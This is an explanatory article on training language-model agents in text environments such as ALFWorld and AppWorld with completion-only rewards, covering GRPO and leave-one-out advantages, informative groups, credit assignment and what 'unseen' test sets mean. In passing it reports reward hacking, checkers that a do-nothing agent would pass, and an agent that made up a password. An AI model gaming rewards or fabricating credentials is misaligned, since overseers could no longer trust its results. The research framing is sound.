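# Completion-only rewards for language-model agents in text environments, and how far the training generalises

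## Text environments, language-model agents and rewards for finishing a task

A language-model agent is a language model that reads a text description of its situation, writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command, often for dozens of turns. The text environment is the program that keeps track of the situation and responds to each command with a new description. It might present a simulated household, a shopping website or a puzzle. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on its own attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an update to the model makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely.

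The simplest scoring rule gives the agent 1 if it finished the task and 0 if it did not. It works wherever a program can check the end result, and it needs no human demonstrations or judgments about which intermediate steps are good. But it provides only a single yes or no for an attempt that may run to thirty commands. Since 2025 several research groups have trained agents this way and reported high scores, often on tasks that they call "unseen". These results raise the questions of how an agent can learn from so little information and how far the learning carries beyond the training tasks. The answer to the second question depends heavily on what "unseen" means.

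### One task, turn by turn

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a simulated household that an agent can explore entirely through text. One of its tasks might be to put a clean mug on the shelf. The following episode is fictional, but its observations follow the sentence templates listed in the paper.

The opening text places the agent in the middle of a room and lists a countertop, a cabinet, a sink basin and a shelf, but does not mention a mug. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes a real opening of this kind, with an armchair and a coffee table. The agent first writes a thought that it must find a mug, wash it and then shelve it, and that mugs are often on countertops. It then writes the action "go to countertop 1", and the environment returns the observation that a knife and some bread are on the countertop.

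On its second turn the agent goes to the cabinet and finds it closed. It opens the cabinet, sees a mug, and picks it up on the fourth turn. It then tries to clean the mug while still at the cabinet, writing "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1", and the environment returns "Nothing happens." ALFWorld returns the same message for a misspelt command, a wrong object name and an action in the wrong place, so the agent has to work out what went wrong. It walks to the sink, cleans the mug, walks to the shelf and puts the mug down. The goal conditions are now met, and the episode ends after nine turns. That is a typical length, as the expert demonstrations that *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) used for ALFWorld average 10.1 turns.

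*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed this cycle of thought, action and observation, and most later work on language-model agents uses it under that name. Formally, it only expands the agent's choices from A, the set of commands the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all strings of language. A thought, which is a choice from L, changes nothing in the household and returns no observation, but it stays in the text that the model reads on later turns, so it can record a plan or what has already been done. Without thoughts, Yao and colleagues saw their agent lose track of the state of the household or fail to split the goal into parts. In ALFWorld they let the model decide when to think, whereas most of the training studies since then require a thought before every action.

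The episode also shows *partial observability*, which means that the agent sees only part of the environment's state. ALFWorld stores the complete state as a list of facts: the mug is in the cabinet, the cabinet is closed, the agent is at the countertop. An action changes that state by fixed rules, but the agent receives only a description of where it is and what its last action did. It could not have known the mug was in the cabinet before opening it, so it has to search and remember where it has already looked.

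A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, given everything the agent has read and written so far. In symbols it is π(a_t | c_t), where the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_t) is the sequence of observations and actions up to turn t. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. An action is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because the model samples its tokens, two runs of the same policy from the same starting state can differ, so one run might open the cabinet at once while another spends ten turns on drawers.

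A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the opening text to the end of the episode. It ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of turns. *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (Fei, Ji and colleagues, 2025) set the limit at 30 turns and added a "done" command that lets the agent stop early. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) allowed 30 turns in ALFWorld during training but 20 in every environment at test time, so a rollout that reached the goal after more than 20 turns could count as a success in training but a failure in testing.

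### Sparse and dense rewards

Under a *completion reward*, the mug episode earns 1 at the end. The reward is sparse because the first eight of the nine turns earn nothing. The final 1 also doesn't distinguish the useful turns from the failed attempt to wash the mug at the cabinet. A rollout earns 0 whether the agent puts a dirty mug on the shelf or walks in circles until time runs out.

A *dense reward* also gives credit for partial progress or for single steps. It could give the agent a little for picking up the mug and a little more once the mug is clean. ALFRED, the visual benchmark from which ALFWorld takes its tasks, already has a measure of this sort. Shridhar and colleagues illustrate it with the task of putting a hot potato on the countertop, which has three goal conditions: heating some object, putting a potato on the countertop, and doing both with the same potato. A cold potato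 on the countertop meets one of the three conditions. By the same count, a dirty mug on the shelf would score one third.

Authors use "dense" in two ways. Some, including Song and colleagues, who refer to "dense final rewards" between 0 and 1, mean a graded score that arrives only at the end. Others mean rewards given during the rollout. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) measures density as the average number of steps per reward, with settings ranging from about ten steps per reward to nearly one. A graded final score distinguishes better failures from worse ones, but it doesn't identify which turn made the difference, as rewards during the rollout can.

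Fei and colleagues argue for rewarding only task completion. They say every hand-written bonus builds in a human guess about how to do the task, and the agent may learn to collect the bonus without doing the task (reward hacking). They also give no reward for correct formatting, reasoning that a badly formatted command fails in the environment anyway. The argument against this approach is that an agent that never finishes a task gets no reward to learn from.

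### The environments

Most of the evidence comes from nine environments, which differ in what the agent reads and writes and in whether they give partial credit by default.

ALFWorld rewards the agent only for finishing a task. It has six task types: pick and place, examine under a lamp, clean and place, heat and place, cool and place, and pick two and place. The agent reads short descriptions of furniture and objects, types commands such as "open", "take" and "heat", and succeeds if the object ends up in the required condition and place. The training set has 3,553 tasks, and the underlying simulator has 120 rooms.

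TextCraft and SearchQA both give all-or-nothing rewards. TextCraft is a crafting game modelled on Minecraft. The agent reads a set of recipes and a target item, and it can get raw materials, craft items or check its inventory. It succeeds only if it makes the target, which can require making several intermediate items in the right order. In SearchQA, the agent answers a question by sending queries to a search engine, reading the results and submitting an answer. Xi and colleagues count the answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

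TextWorld generates text adventure games in which an agent reads room descriptions and types commands such as "go south" to complete a quest. Experimenters set the number of rooms, objects and quest steps. A game labelled "w2-o3-q4" has two rooms, three objects and a four-step quest. Experimenters also choose whether to reward the agent only for finishing the quest or for steps along the way, which makes TextWorld convenient for comparing the two kinds of reward.

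WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, gives partial credit. The agent searches, clicks and buys a product to match an instruction, such as a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. The score is the share of requested attributes that the purchase covers, while the success rate counts only purchases that meet every requirement. A nightstand in the wrong finish therefore earns most of the score but counts as a failure. The prompted agent of Yao and colleagues averaged 66.6 on the score but fully succeeded on 40% of instructions.

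In ScienceWorld, an agent carries out school-level science experiments in a building of about ten connected rooms. The environment has more than 200 types of object and 25 kinds of action, and it simulates heat and electricity. The final score runs from 0 to 1, with credit for partial completion. Many studies use an "easy" mode that lets the agent teleport between rooms and opens all containers in advance, so their scores reflect planning more than navigation. Fei and colleagues trained in this environment with a 0-or-1 reward in place of the default graded one.

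BabyAI is a grid world with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. In its text version, the agent reads where objects are relative to itself, carries out instructions such as going to the yellow ball, and can ask for a list of available actions. Xi and colleagues class its reward as dense, although the original platform gives a reward only on success and reduces it with the number of steps taken, so partial progress earns nothing.

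Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto target squares in a small grid. The agent sees the grid as characters and can move up, down, left or right. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong move can make a puzzle unsolvable many turns before the rollout ends. The common implementation gives a small penalty for every step, a reward for each box on a target, and a larger bonus when all the boxes are in place.

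AppWorld simulates a person's everyday apps, such as email, payments and music. The agent writes code that calls the apps, reads the output and writes more code. Test programs check the final state of the apps for the requested changes and for unwanted side effects. The benchmark counts a task as complete only if every test passes, but a trainer can also use the share of tests passed as a dense reward.

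### From demonstrations to trial and error

The usual alternative to reinforcement learning, and often the stage before it, is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on expert rollouts, which may be written by people, a stronger model or a rule-based program. The trainer joins the instruction, actions and observations of each rollout into one long text and adjusts the model to predict the expert's next token. Only the tokens the agent would have to write, its thoughts and actions, count towards the loss, so the model reads the observations but does not learn to produce them. In older literature this is called behavioural cloning. The model can learn from every turn of every demonstration, but Song and colleagues argue that the method is weak because the agent never explores. For example, if the demonstrator always walks to the sink before washing the mug, the model has no example of what to do when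 the environment replies "Nothing happens."

Reinforcement learning in text games is older than language-model agents. TextWorld dates from 2018, and its early agents were small networks, many of which chose from a list of valid commands supplied by the game. In 2020, Shridhar and colleagues tried the harder task of training an agent to write its own commands token by token, with a reward only for completing the goal. The agent made no meaningful progress. They estimated the chance of randomly producing a grammatical and sensible ten-token command at about 7 in 10^44, and they trained the agent to imitate a rule-based expert instead.

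Pretrained language models removed that obstacle, because a model trained on a great deal of English already writes "open cabinet 1" fairly often. Yao and colleagues did no training in ALFWorld and simply let a frozen model play after showing it two worked examples. GLAM, by Carta and colleagues (2023), was an early case of online training, in which the model learns from rollouts it produces as training goes on. It used reinforcement learning in a text version of BabyAI, and the model scored a short list of possible actions instead of writing freely. Online reinforcement learning did not become standard immediately. A year later Song and colleagues still judged it too unstable and inefficient for language-model agents, and they trained on stored pairs of successful and failed rollouts instead.

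In 2024, DeepSeek researchers published GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method for training models in mathematical reasoning. It scores several attempts at the same problem against one another, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used GRPO to show that simple automatic checks of final answers could greatly improve a model's reasoning. Those problems were single-turn, meaning the model wrote one long answer and received one verdict. During 2025, several groups, including Fei and colleagues, and Wang and Ammanabrolu, applied this approach to agents that act over many turns.

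Its success depended on a model that could already complete some of the tasks. Given a suitable prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model that Fei and colleagues used could finish about three ALFWorld tasks in ten before any training. They wrote the prompt partly to make early successes more likely, listing the permitted commands and warning about common errors. So "learning from the completion reward alone" means only that the agent received no other reward. It still started with instructions and a good deal of knowledge about kitchens.

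### Four meanings of "unseen"

Suppose an agent is trained on the mug task and others like it, then tested on "unseen" tasks. "Unseen" could mean any of four things, listed here from nearest to farthest from the training data.

A *new instance* is a task of a familiar kind in a familiar environment, but with a new room, object or layout. Both of ALFWorld's standard test sets consist of new instances, because all six task types and all the commands appear in training. The "seen" set has 140 tasks in rooms used for training, with the objects moved around. The "unseen" set has 134 tasks in rooms that do not occur in training, with different furniture and layouts. For example, an agent trained to wash mugs might have to wash one in a new kitchen.

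A *harder task* keeps the environment and its rules but requires more of the agent. Wang and Ammanabrolu train on TextWorld games with two rooms, three objects and four-step quests, and test on games with four rooms, six objects and eight-step quests. Xi and colleagues define difficulty by outcome: a task is hard if an untrained model usually fails it over eight attempts. The two definitions can rank tasks differently, because an untrained model may fail a short task that needs one odd command but finish a long one in which every step is obvious.

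A *held-out task type* is a kind of task that the trainer leaves out of training while keeping the environment the same. For example, an agent might train only on pick-and-place tasks and then be tested on cleaning, heating and cooling objects. It has already encountered the rooms and the command format in training, but has never been rewarded for cleaning an object in the sink.

A *held-out environment* changes what the agent reads, which actions it can take and what background knowledge is useful. Xi and colleagues train an agent in one environment and test it in four others. An agent trained in ALFWorld may be tested in WebShop, where it reads pages of product listings, can only "search" and "click", and benefits from knowing how shops describe furniture rather than where people keep mugs.

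Published descriptions do not distinguish between these. Fei and colleagues refer to "previously unseen environments" in their abstract, but they tested on new rooms in ALFWorld and new task instances in ScienceWorld, and they had trained in both environments. Descriptions of the same test set can also differ. Song and colleagues describe ScienceWorld's "unseen" tasks as unseen task variations, while Fei and colleagues describe them as entirely new rooms. The same problem arises with agents that are prompted without any training. The ReAct agent played ALFWorld's 134 unseen games with worked examples of the same task type in its prompt, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance to the close similarity between those examples and the test task.

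A high score on one test is weak evidence that an agent will do well on a test further from its training, because the knowledge that was enough for the first may not help with the second. Training on the mug task, for example, could teach an agent a fixed routine (search, take, wash, shelve), which works in any new kitchen but fails when the task is to warm the mug. It could also teach the agent that appliances work only when it stands next to them, which helps with warming as well as washing but is useless in a web shop. Or the agent could learn to check the result of each action before planning the next, which could help everywhere. All three raise the score on new rooms, so a high score there doesn't show which the agent has learned.

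Some of what an agent learns may even hurt its performance in environments less like the one it trained in. In ALFWorld, CDs are on dining tables more often than in drawers or on shelves. Fei and colleagues found that their trained agent had learned this. When asked where a CD was most likely to be, it gave the right answer for ALFWorld, while an agent trained on demonstrations relied on ordinary expectations. That knowledge helps in every new ALFWorld room, but it would send the agent to the wrong place in a household simulator that kept its CDs in drawers.

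## How a group of attempts turns one success signal into a training update

A reward of 1 is hard to interpret on its own. If an agent shelves the mug nineteen times in twenty, one more success is no reason to change its behaviour. If it succeeds once in twenty, that one rollout probably contains something worth repeating. Training methods therefore compute an *advantage* by subtracting a *baseline*, an estimate of what the agent usually earns on the task, from each reward.

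PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), long the usual method for language models, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the final reward from any point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it has to make a prediction at every token, although usually only the last token receives a score. GRPO's baseline is instead the average reward of several attempts at the same task.

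### Running and scoring a group

At each training step in ALFWorld, Fei and colleagues pick 128 tasks and make five copies of each, with the same instruction and starting state. The model plays all 640 copies in parallel with its weights fixed. The copies play out differently because the model samples its words. Each played copy is a rollout, and the five rollouts of one task form a *group*. When they have all ended, each receives a completion reward of 1 or 0.

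GRPO then turns the n rewards in a group into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

Suppose 2 rollouts in a group of 8 succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all 8 fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group's rewards.

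Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule in *Explore More, Drift Less*. With k successes in n rollouts, each success gets an advantage of √((n − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(n − k)). The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the rarer outcome gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. A lone success in a group of 8 weighs seven times as much as each failure.

A single scoring error can therefore distort the update. Suppose all 8 rollouts complete the task, but a server crash changes one score to 0. The group should have had no effect, but the correct rollout with the false 0 gets −2.65. Pu and colleagues, who trained an agent in AppWorld with a recipe they call CANOPY, remove rollouts that crashed because of the server before they compute the mean. They keep the 0 if the agent's own code caused the crash. Their runs stalled at about 47% of tasks before they stabilised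 their servers, and comparable recipes later reached 73 to 74%. They could not tell how much of the difference came from false zeros and how much from lost episodes.

### The leave-one-out baseline

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied a slightly different baseline to language models. The method, called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out or RLOO, compares each rollout with the average of the others:

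A_i = r_i − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j

Each rollout is left out of its own baseline so that the baseline doesn't bias the update. The basic update multiplies the reward of a rollout y by the gradient of log π(y), the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely. Subtracting a baseline b that doesn't depend on y changes the average update by −b Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y), which equals −b ∇Σ_y π(y). This is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the baseline reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. The leave-one-out average is such a baseline, and *Long-MDR* (2026) uses it to train research agents that search over many turns.

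GRPO's mean includes the rollout's own reward, but this matters little. As Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, the leave-one-out advantage is exactly n/(n − 1) times the reward's distance from the group mean. The more important difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For a group of 8, the two methods give these advantages:

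| Successes in 8 | GRPO: success | GRPO: failure | Leave-one-out: success | Leave-one-out: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Within a group, the ratio of a success's advantage to a failure's is the same under both methods. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how much one task counts relative to another. Under GRPO, the absolute advantages in an evenly split group add up to 1.5 times those in a group with one success, compared with 2.3 times under leave-one-out. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always completes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and recommends removing the division, in a variant named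 Dr. GRPO.

In AppWorld, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation. Their method, LOOP, combines the leave-one-out baseline with PPO's update rule. Their agent completed 71.3% of the standard test tasks without the division and 61.9% with it. But they rewarded the share of tests passed, so the scores in a group could be almost equal, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. With 0-or-1 rewards and their group size of six, the standard deviation of a group with both successes and failures is always between 0.37 and 0.5. The division should therefore do less harm under a completion reward than their result suggests.

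### From advantages to a new policy

GRPO gives the advantage of a rollout to every token the agent wrote in it. The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. For rollout i with |o_i| tokens, the quantity to maximise is

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min[ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i] − β D_{i,t} }

Here θ is the model's weights, and ρ_{i,t} is the probability of token t under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. Before the first update, every ρ is 1. If a token has a positive advantage, an update pushes its ρ above 1. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the token stops contributing to the update once its ρ passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops contributing once its ρ falls below 0.8. This *clipping* limits how far one batch of rollouts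 can move the policy.

Clipping has an effect only if the trainer makes several updates from the same batch. With one update per batch, which is how *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO, ρ is still 1 when the trainer computes the gradient, so the trainer just multiplies each token's gradient by the advantage of its rollout. Pu and colleagues also made one update per batch and logged no clipped tokens in 90 training steps. Ahmadian and colleagues found that even in PPO runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss and removing it made no meaningful difference, though their models were learning from human preferences rather than from play in an environment.

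The last term is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates it for each token as D = x − log x − 1, where x is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current policy. When the two probabilities are equal, x is 1 and the penalty is 0. If training has made the token twice as likely, x is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19; if half as likely, x is 2 and the penalty is about 0.31. The coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, which was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.0001 in the AppWorld runs of Pu and colleagues. The penalty applies even when every rollout in a group gets the same score, so such a group can still move the policy back towards the reference model.

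### Rollouts with many turns

In mathematics, where GRPO began, the model writes the whole answer. A rollout in a text environment also contains text that the environment wrote, such as "Nothing happens." As in supervised fine-tuning, the trainer has to *mask* these tokens, or leave them out of the sum. Chen and colleagues derive this from the probability of a rollout, which is the product of the probabilities of the agent's own tokens, times a factor that depends on whether the environment would really have responded that way. That factor doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it drops out of the gradient. The environment's text still influences the update, because the agent read it before choosing its next words.

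Fei and colleagues call their version of GRPO *Interactive Policy Optimization*. It keeps the group-normalised advantage and the KL penalty, and changes the unit of the update from a token to a turn. If φ_t is the thought and a_t the action at turn t, and τ_{<t} is everything before that turn, the ratio becomes

ρ_t = π_θ(φ_t, a_t | τ_{<t}) / π_old(φ_t, a_t | τ_{<t})

The probability of a turn is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If an update makes each of 50 tokens 1% more likely, every token ratio is 1.01, which is within the usual clipping limit. But the turn ratio is 1.01^50 ≈ 1.64, which is well past the limit, so the whole turn stops contributing to the update.

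Using one ratio per turn may be a disadvantage. In AppWorld, Chen and colleagues' agents completed 71.3% of the standard test tasks when trained with a ratio for each token, 64.1% with one for each turn, and 53.3% with one for each rollout. Training with the larger units was unstable, and clipping often stopped it. Fei and colleagues did not compare their turn-level ratio with a token-level one, so their agent's success doesn't show that the change helped. With only one update per batch, every ratio is 1 and the choice affects only the averaging. Interactive Policy Optimization divides by the number of turns in a rollout, and GRPO divides by the number of tokens.

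### The chance of an informative group

Under a completion reward, a group is *informative* only if it contains at least one success and one failure. Suppose each rollout of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n succeed with probability p^n, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of an informative group is what remains:

P(informative) = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

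| Success rate p | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 8% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 34% | 81% |
| 0.31 | 84% | 95% | over 99% |
| 0.50 | 94% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 15% | 48% |

The row for 0.31 is roughly where Fei and colleagues started, since their untrained model completed 31% of ALFWorld tasks. If every task had that success rate, 84% of their groups of five would have been informative. But the tasks varied in difficulty. The model completed about 20% of those that involve placing two objects, and a much higher share of the simple pick-and-place tasks. The formula is concave in p (its graph bends downwards everywhere), so variation between tasks always lowers the average share of informative groups, which makes 84% an upper limit. If half the tasks had a success rate of 2% and half had 60%, the mean would still be 31%, but only about 50% of groups would be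 informative. In the extreme case, where the model always completes 31% of tasks and never completes the rest, no group would be informative.

If p is 0, no group size helps, so a completion reward needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. The agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained from scratch, for example, would have received only zero rewards. Ahmadian and colleagues add that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each point, so the updates are less noisy than the huge number of possible texts would suggest.

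Groups also stop being informative when the agent succeeds at nearly every task. At a 98% success rate, only about one in ten groups of five attempts is informative. In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld logs, groups in which every rollout failed disappeared within about ten steps, and groups in which every rollout succeeded later became dominant. The hardest tasks remained informative longest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that a run with no informative groups can look healthy because the loss keeps changing.

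He, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in mathematical training in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*. With models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they found that 28 to 45% of the groups of answers to one problem had identical rewards and so gave no signal. Across 245 combinations of model size, difficulty and group size, the share of uninformative groups early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Some of this correlation must arise because weak models on hard problems produce more all-failure groups and also finish with lower accuracy.

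One remedy is to use larger groups. For small p, Pu and colleagues estimate that a group needs n ≈ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) rollouts to have a chance c of being informative. For an 80% chance, a task with p = 0.05 needs 32 rollouts, and one with p = 0.01 needs 161. They argue that other researchers gave up on hard tasks, or turned to denser rewards, because their groups were too small.

However, larger groups also take more compute. Consider 96 rollouts of a task with p = 0.05. They give about four informative groups on average when split into 12 groups of 8, but between two and three when split into 3 groups of 32. The expected number of successes is 4.8 in both cases. The larger group size makes the task much more likely to contribute to any given update, and it compares each success with more failures. Pu and colleagues say they did not compare group sizes at equal compute, and they call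 this the most important check still to be done on their central claim.

*DAPO* (2025) uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups with identical scores and runs new ones until the batch is full of informative groups. For a task with p = 0.05 and groups of 8, it has to run about three groups for each one it keeps. *DAPO* reports reaching the same performance in less time, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling added substantial overhead and did not reliably improve results. He et al. instead add imaginary rewards to uninformative groups when they compute the mean and standard deviation, which gives every rollout in an all-failure group a negative advantage. They report accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points in mathematics, but the update is biased and pushes the agent away from everything it tried in an all-failure group,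 without evidence about what would have worked.

### Equal credit for every step

In the mug episode, GRPO gives the failed attempt to wash the mug at the cabinet the same positive advantage as the command that found the mug. When a rollout fails on its last step, GRPO also penalises all the sensible steps that came before. Working out which actions contributed to an outcome is called the *credit-assignment problem*, and it gets harder as rollouts get longer. The AppWorld rollouts of Pu and colleagues averaged 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens, with a single advantage value for each rollout.

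Training can still work because the errors partly cancel over many rollouts. In a group with 2 successes in 8 rollouts, an action gets +1.73 for each success it appears in and −0.58 for each failure. If the agent tries to wash the mug while away from the sink in one success and five failures, that command gets a total of −1.15 and becomes less likely. If it walks to the sink in both successes and one failure, that command gets +2.89. An action that is equally common in successes and failures gets a total near zero. GRPO therefore reinforces whatever occurs more often in successes, including coincidences, which take many groups to average out. Methods that also compare single steps can do better. *RoboAgent* (2026) reports 72.8% on ALFWorld for a small model trained with one advantage per rollout and 86.7% with step-level comparisons added.

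The same arithmetic explains how invalid actions can become rarer without a penalty. An invalid action changes nothing and uses up a turn. With a limit of 30 turns, rollouts full of invalid actions run out of turns more often, so such actions are more common in failures. When Fei and colleagues trained in ScienceWorld, the average rollout fell from about 20 actions to 12.5, and invalid actions had nearly vanished after 50 training steps. Chen and colleagues found that errors in their AppWorld agent's code fell from 0.23 to 0.08 per turn, although the reward depended only on the final result. The agent also became less likely to give up after an error, or to make up a password when it could have looked up the real one.

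Neither study isolated the cause. The explanation also doesn't cover invalid actions that do not reduce the chance of success, because comparing successes with failures gives no reason to avoid them. An agent with plenty of spare turns could keep making these harmless mistakes, although GRPO discourages them indirectly through the way it averages over tokens.

### Long rollouts count for less per token

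In the GRPO formula, the factor 1/|o_i| divides each rollout's contribution by its length in tokens. Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens per turn and succeeds once in 9 turns (450 tokens) and once in 30 turns (1,500 tokens). Both rollouts get the same advantage, but each token in the shorter one has more than three times the weight. Training therefore reinforces each action more strongly in successes without wasted turns.

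Dividing by length also gives a failed rollout that runs to the turn limit a weaker penalty per token than one that fails quickly. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this encourages long wrong answers in mathematics, and found that removing the division made wrong answers considerably shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also traces longer outputs to training on incorrect answers. In text environments, outputs don't necessarily get longer. In ScienceWorld, the total text that Fei and colleagues' agent wrote per rollout fell from about 900 tokens to 500, probably because a text environment ends the episode on success, so long rollouts are disproportionately failures and the agent learns to avoid them.

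Pu and colleagues object to dividing by rollout length for a different reason. An agent that makes a mistake, notices it and recovers will usually have a long rollout, so the division reduces the weight of the tokens that show how to recover. Pu and colleagues instead add up the contributions of all the agent's tokens in the batch and divide once by their total number, so every token counts equally. The drawback is that a long rollout then has more total influence than a short one, even if it contains no more useful actions.

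### Repeated training on the same tasks

Text environments often supply few training tasks. Pu and colleagues had 90 in AppWorld and ran 32 rollouts of each task at each of 90 training steps, so the agent attempted every task 2,880 times. Each update makes the successful rollouts more likely to appear in the next batch, so the policy can settle on a few routines and stop trying others.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call one form of this the "Echo Trap" in *RAGEN*. They trained models with 0.5 billion parameters on Sokoban and two other simple games. The models wrote varied reasoning at first but later repeated the same phrases, and performance collapsed in several runs. The spread of rewards within groups often shrank before the collapse. In one run on a game about crossing a frozen lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and average reward collapsed around step 90. A shrinking spread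 is an ambiguous warning, though, because it also occurs when an agent masters its tasks. Training only on the tasks with the most varied outcomes delayed or prevented the collapse in PPO runs and helped GRPO modestly.

The KL penalty can limit this narrowing, but researchers disagree about whether it is needed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues for dropping it. In training from human preferences, the policy has to stay close to the reward model's training data because the reward model is accurate only for similar text. A program that checks whether the mug is on the shelf is accurate whatever text the policy produces. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed for a reference model. Chen and colleagues found that the penalty lowered GRPO's score on AppWorld by one to three percentage points.

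Pu and colleagues reply that the penalty has a second purpose when training repeatedly returns to the same tasks. They measured *entropy*, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Runs with and without the penalty looked almost the same until about step 70. By step 90, entropy was 0.217 with the penalty. Without it, entropy was 0.038 and the gradients had become enormous.

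Yet LOOP's policy did not collapse, even though it was trained on only 72 tasks with no KL penalty. When Chen and colleagues ran their trained agent 100 times on one task, it succeeded 98 times, with 94 different sequences of app calls and four recognisably different strategies. So a small set of tasks doesn't by itself cause narrowing. The two studies also differ in model, reward, group size and number of rollouts per task, and any of these could explain why only one run narrowed.

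Another possible defence is to train *on-policy*, using only rollouts from the current version of the policy. In *DeepSeekMath*, training on the current model's correct answers worked about as well at first as training on the starting model's answers, but clearly better later, when the two models differed more. In a stricter test, Pu and colleagues split each batch in half and made two updates, so the rollouts used for the second update were one version out of date. Entropy fell to 0.036, about as low as without the KL penalty. But the split also doubled the number of updates and made each one noisier, so they don't attribute the fall to the outdated rollouts alone. They also trained each variant only once.

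Chen and colleagues found no consistent harm from reusing rollouts for several updates. With GRPO's advantages and no KL penalty, their agent completed 59.0% of the standard AppWorld test tasks when trained with one update per batch and 61.9% with several. But on the harder test set, it completed 42.7% with one update and 39.8% with several.

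## Denser rewards: their forms and what theory guarantees

In group training with a completion reward, the agent learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, and in an informative group every step of a rollout gets the same credit. Denser rewards address one or both problems by adding information from the environment, rules the trainer writes, a closer comparison of outcomes, or an automatic search for a better scoring rule.

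### Partial credit from the environment

Some environments, such as WebShop and AppWorld, already measure partial success. If one failed AppWorld rollout passes 3 of 10 tests and another passes 6, rewarding the share of tests passed gives them 0.3 and 0.6, so the agent can learn from a group of failures. But GRPO still gives every step of a rollout the same credit.

An environment can also reward a subgoal. *LongRLVR* (2026) does this for questions about long documents, rewarding the model for identifying the right evidence as well as for answering correctly. With the answer reward alone, the signal for finding evidence fades as the task gets more complex. For example, if an answer depends on five passages and the model has found two, finding a third will rarely change whether its answer is correct.

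Partial credit depends on what the checker counts. For example, an agent that does nothing would pass AppWorld's tests for unwanted side effects.

### Hand-written rewards for steps

A trainer can also reward how an agent works. In *RLVMR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) have the agent tag its steps with labels such as planning, exploration and reflection. A program scores the tagged steps by fixed rules, and the trainer combines these scores with the completion reward. A rule could, for instance, reward an exploration step that opens a container for the first time. The mug agent would then receive some reward for opening the cabinet even if it later ran out of turns.

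Zhang and colleagues argue that a completion reward reinforces whatever path led to success, including clumsy ones, and that this makes agents brittle. But a step that looks like good reasoning may not help. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* criticises most step rewards as correlational, because they reinforce steps that resemble retrieval, reflection or checking without estimating whether those steps contributed to success. It instead estimates a step's contribution by intervening on the step, for example by deleting it.

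### Comparing actions taken from the same state

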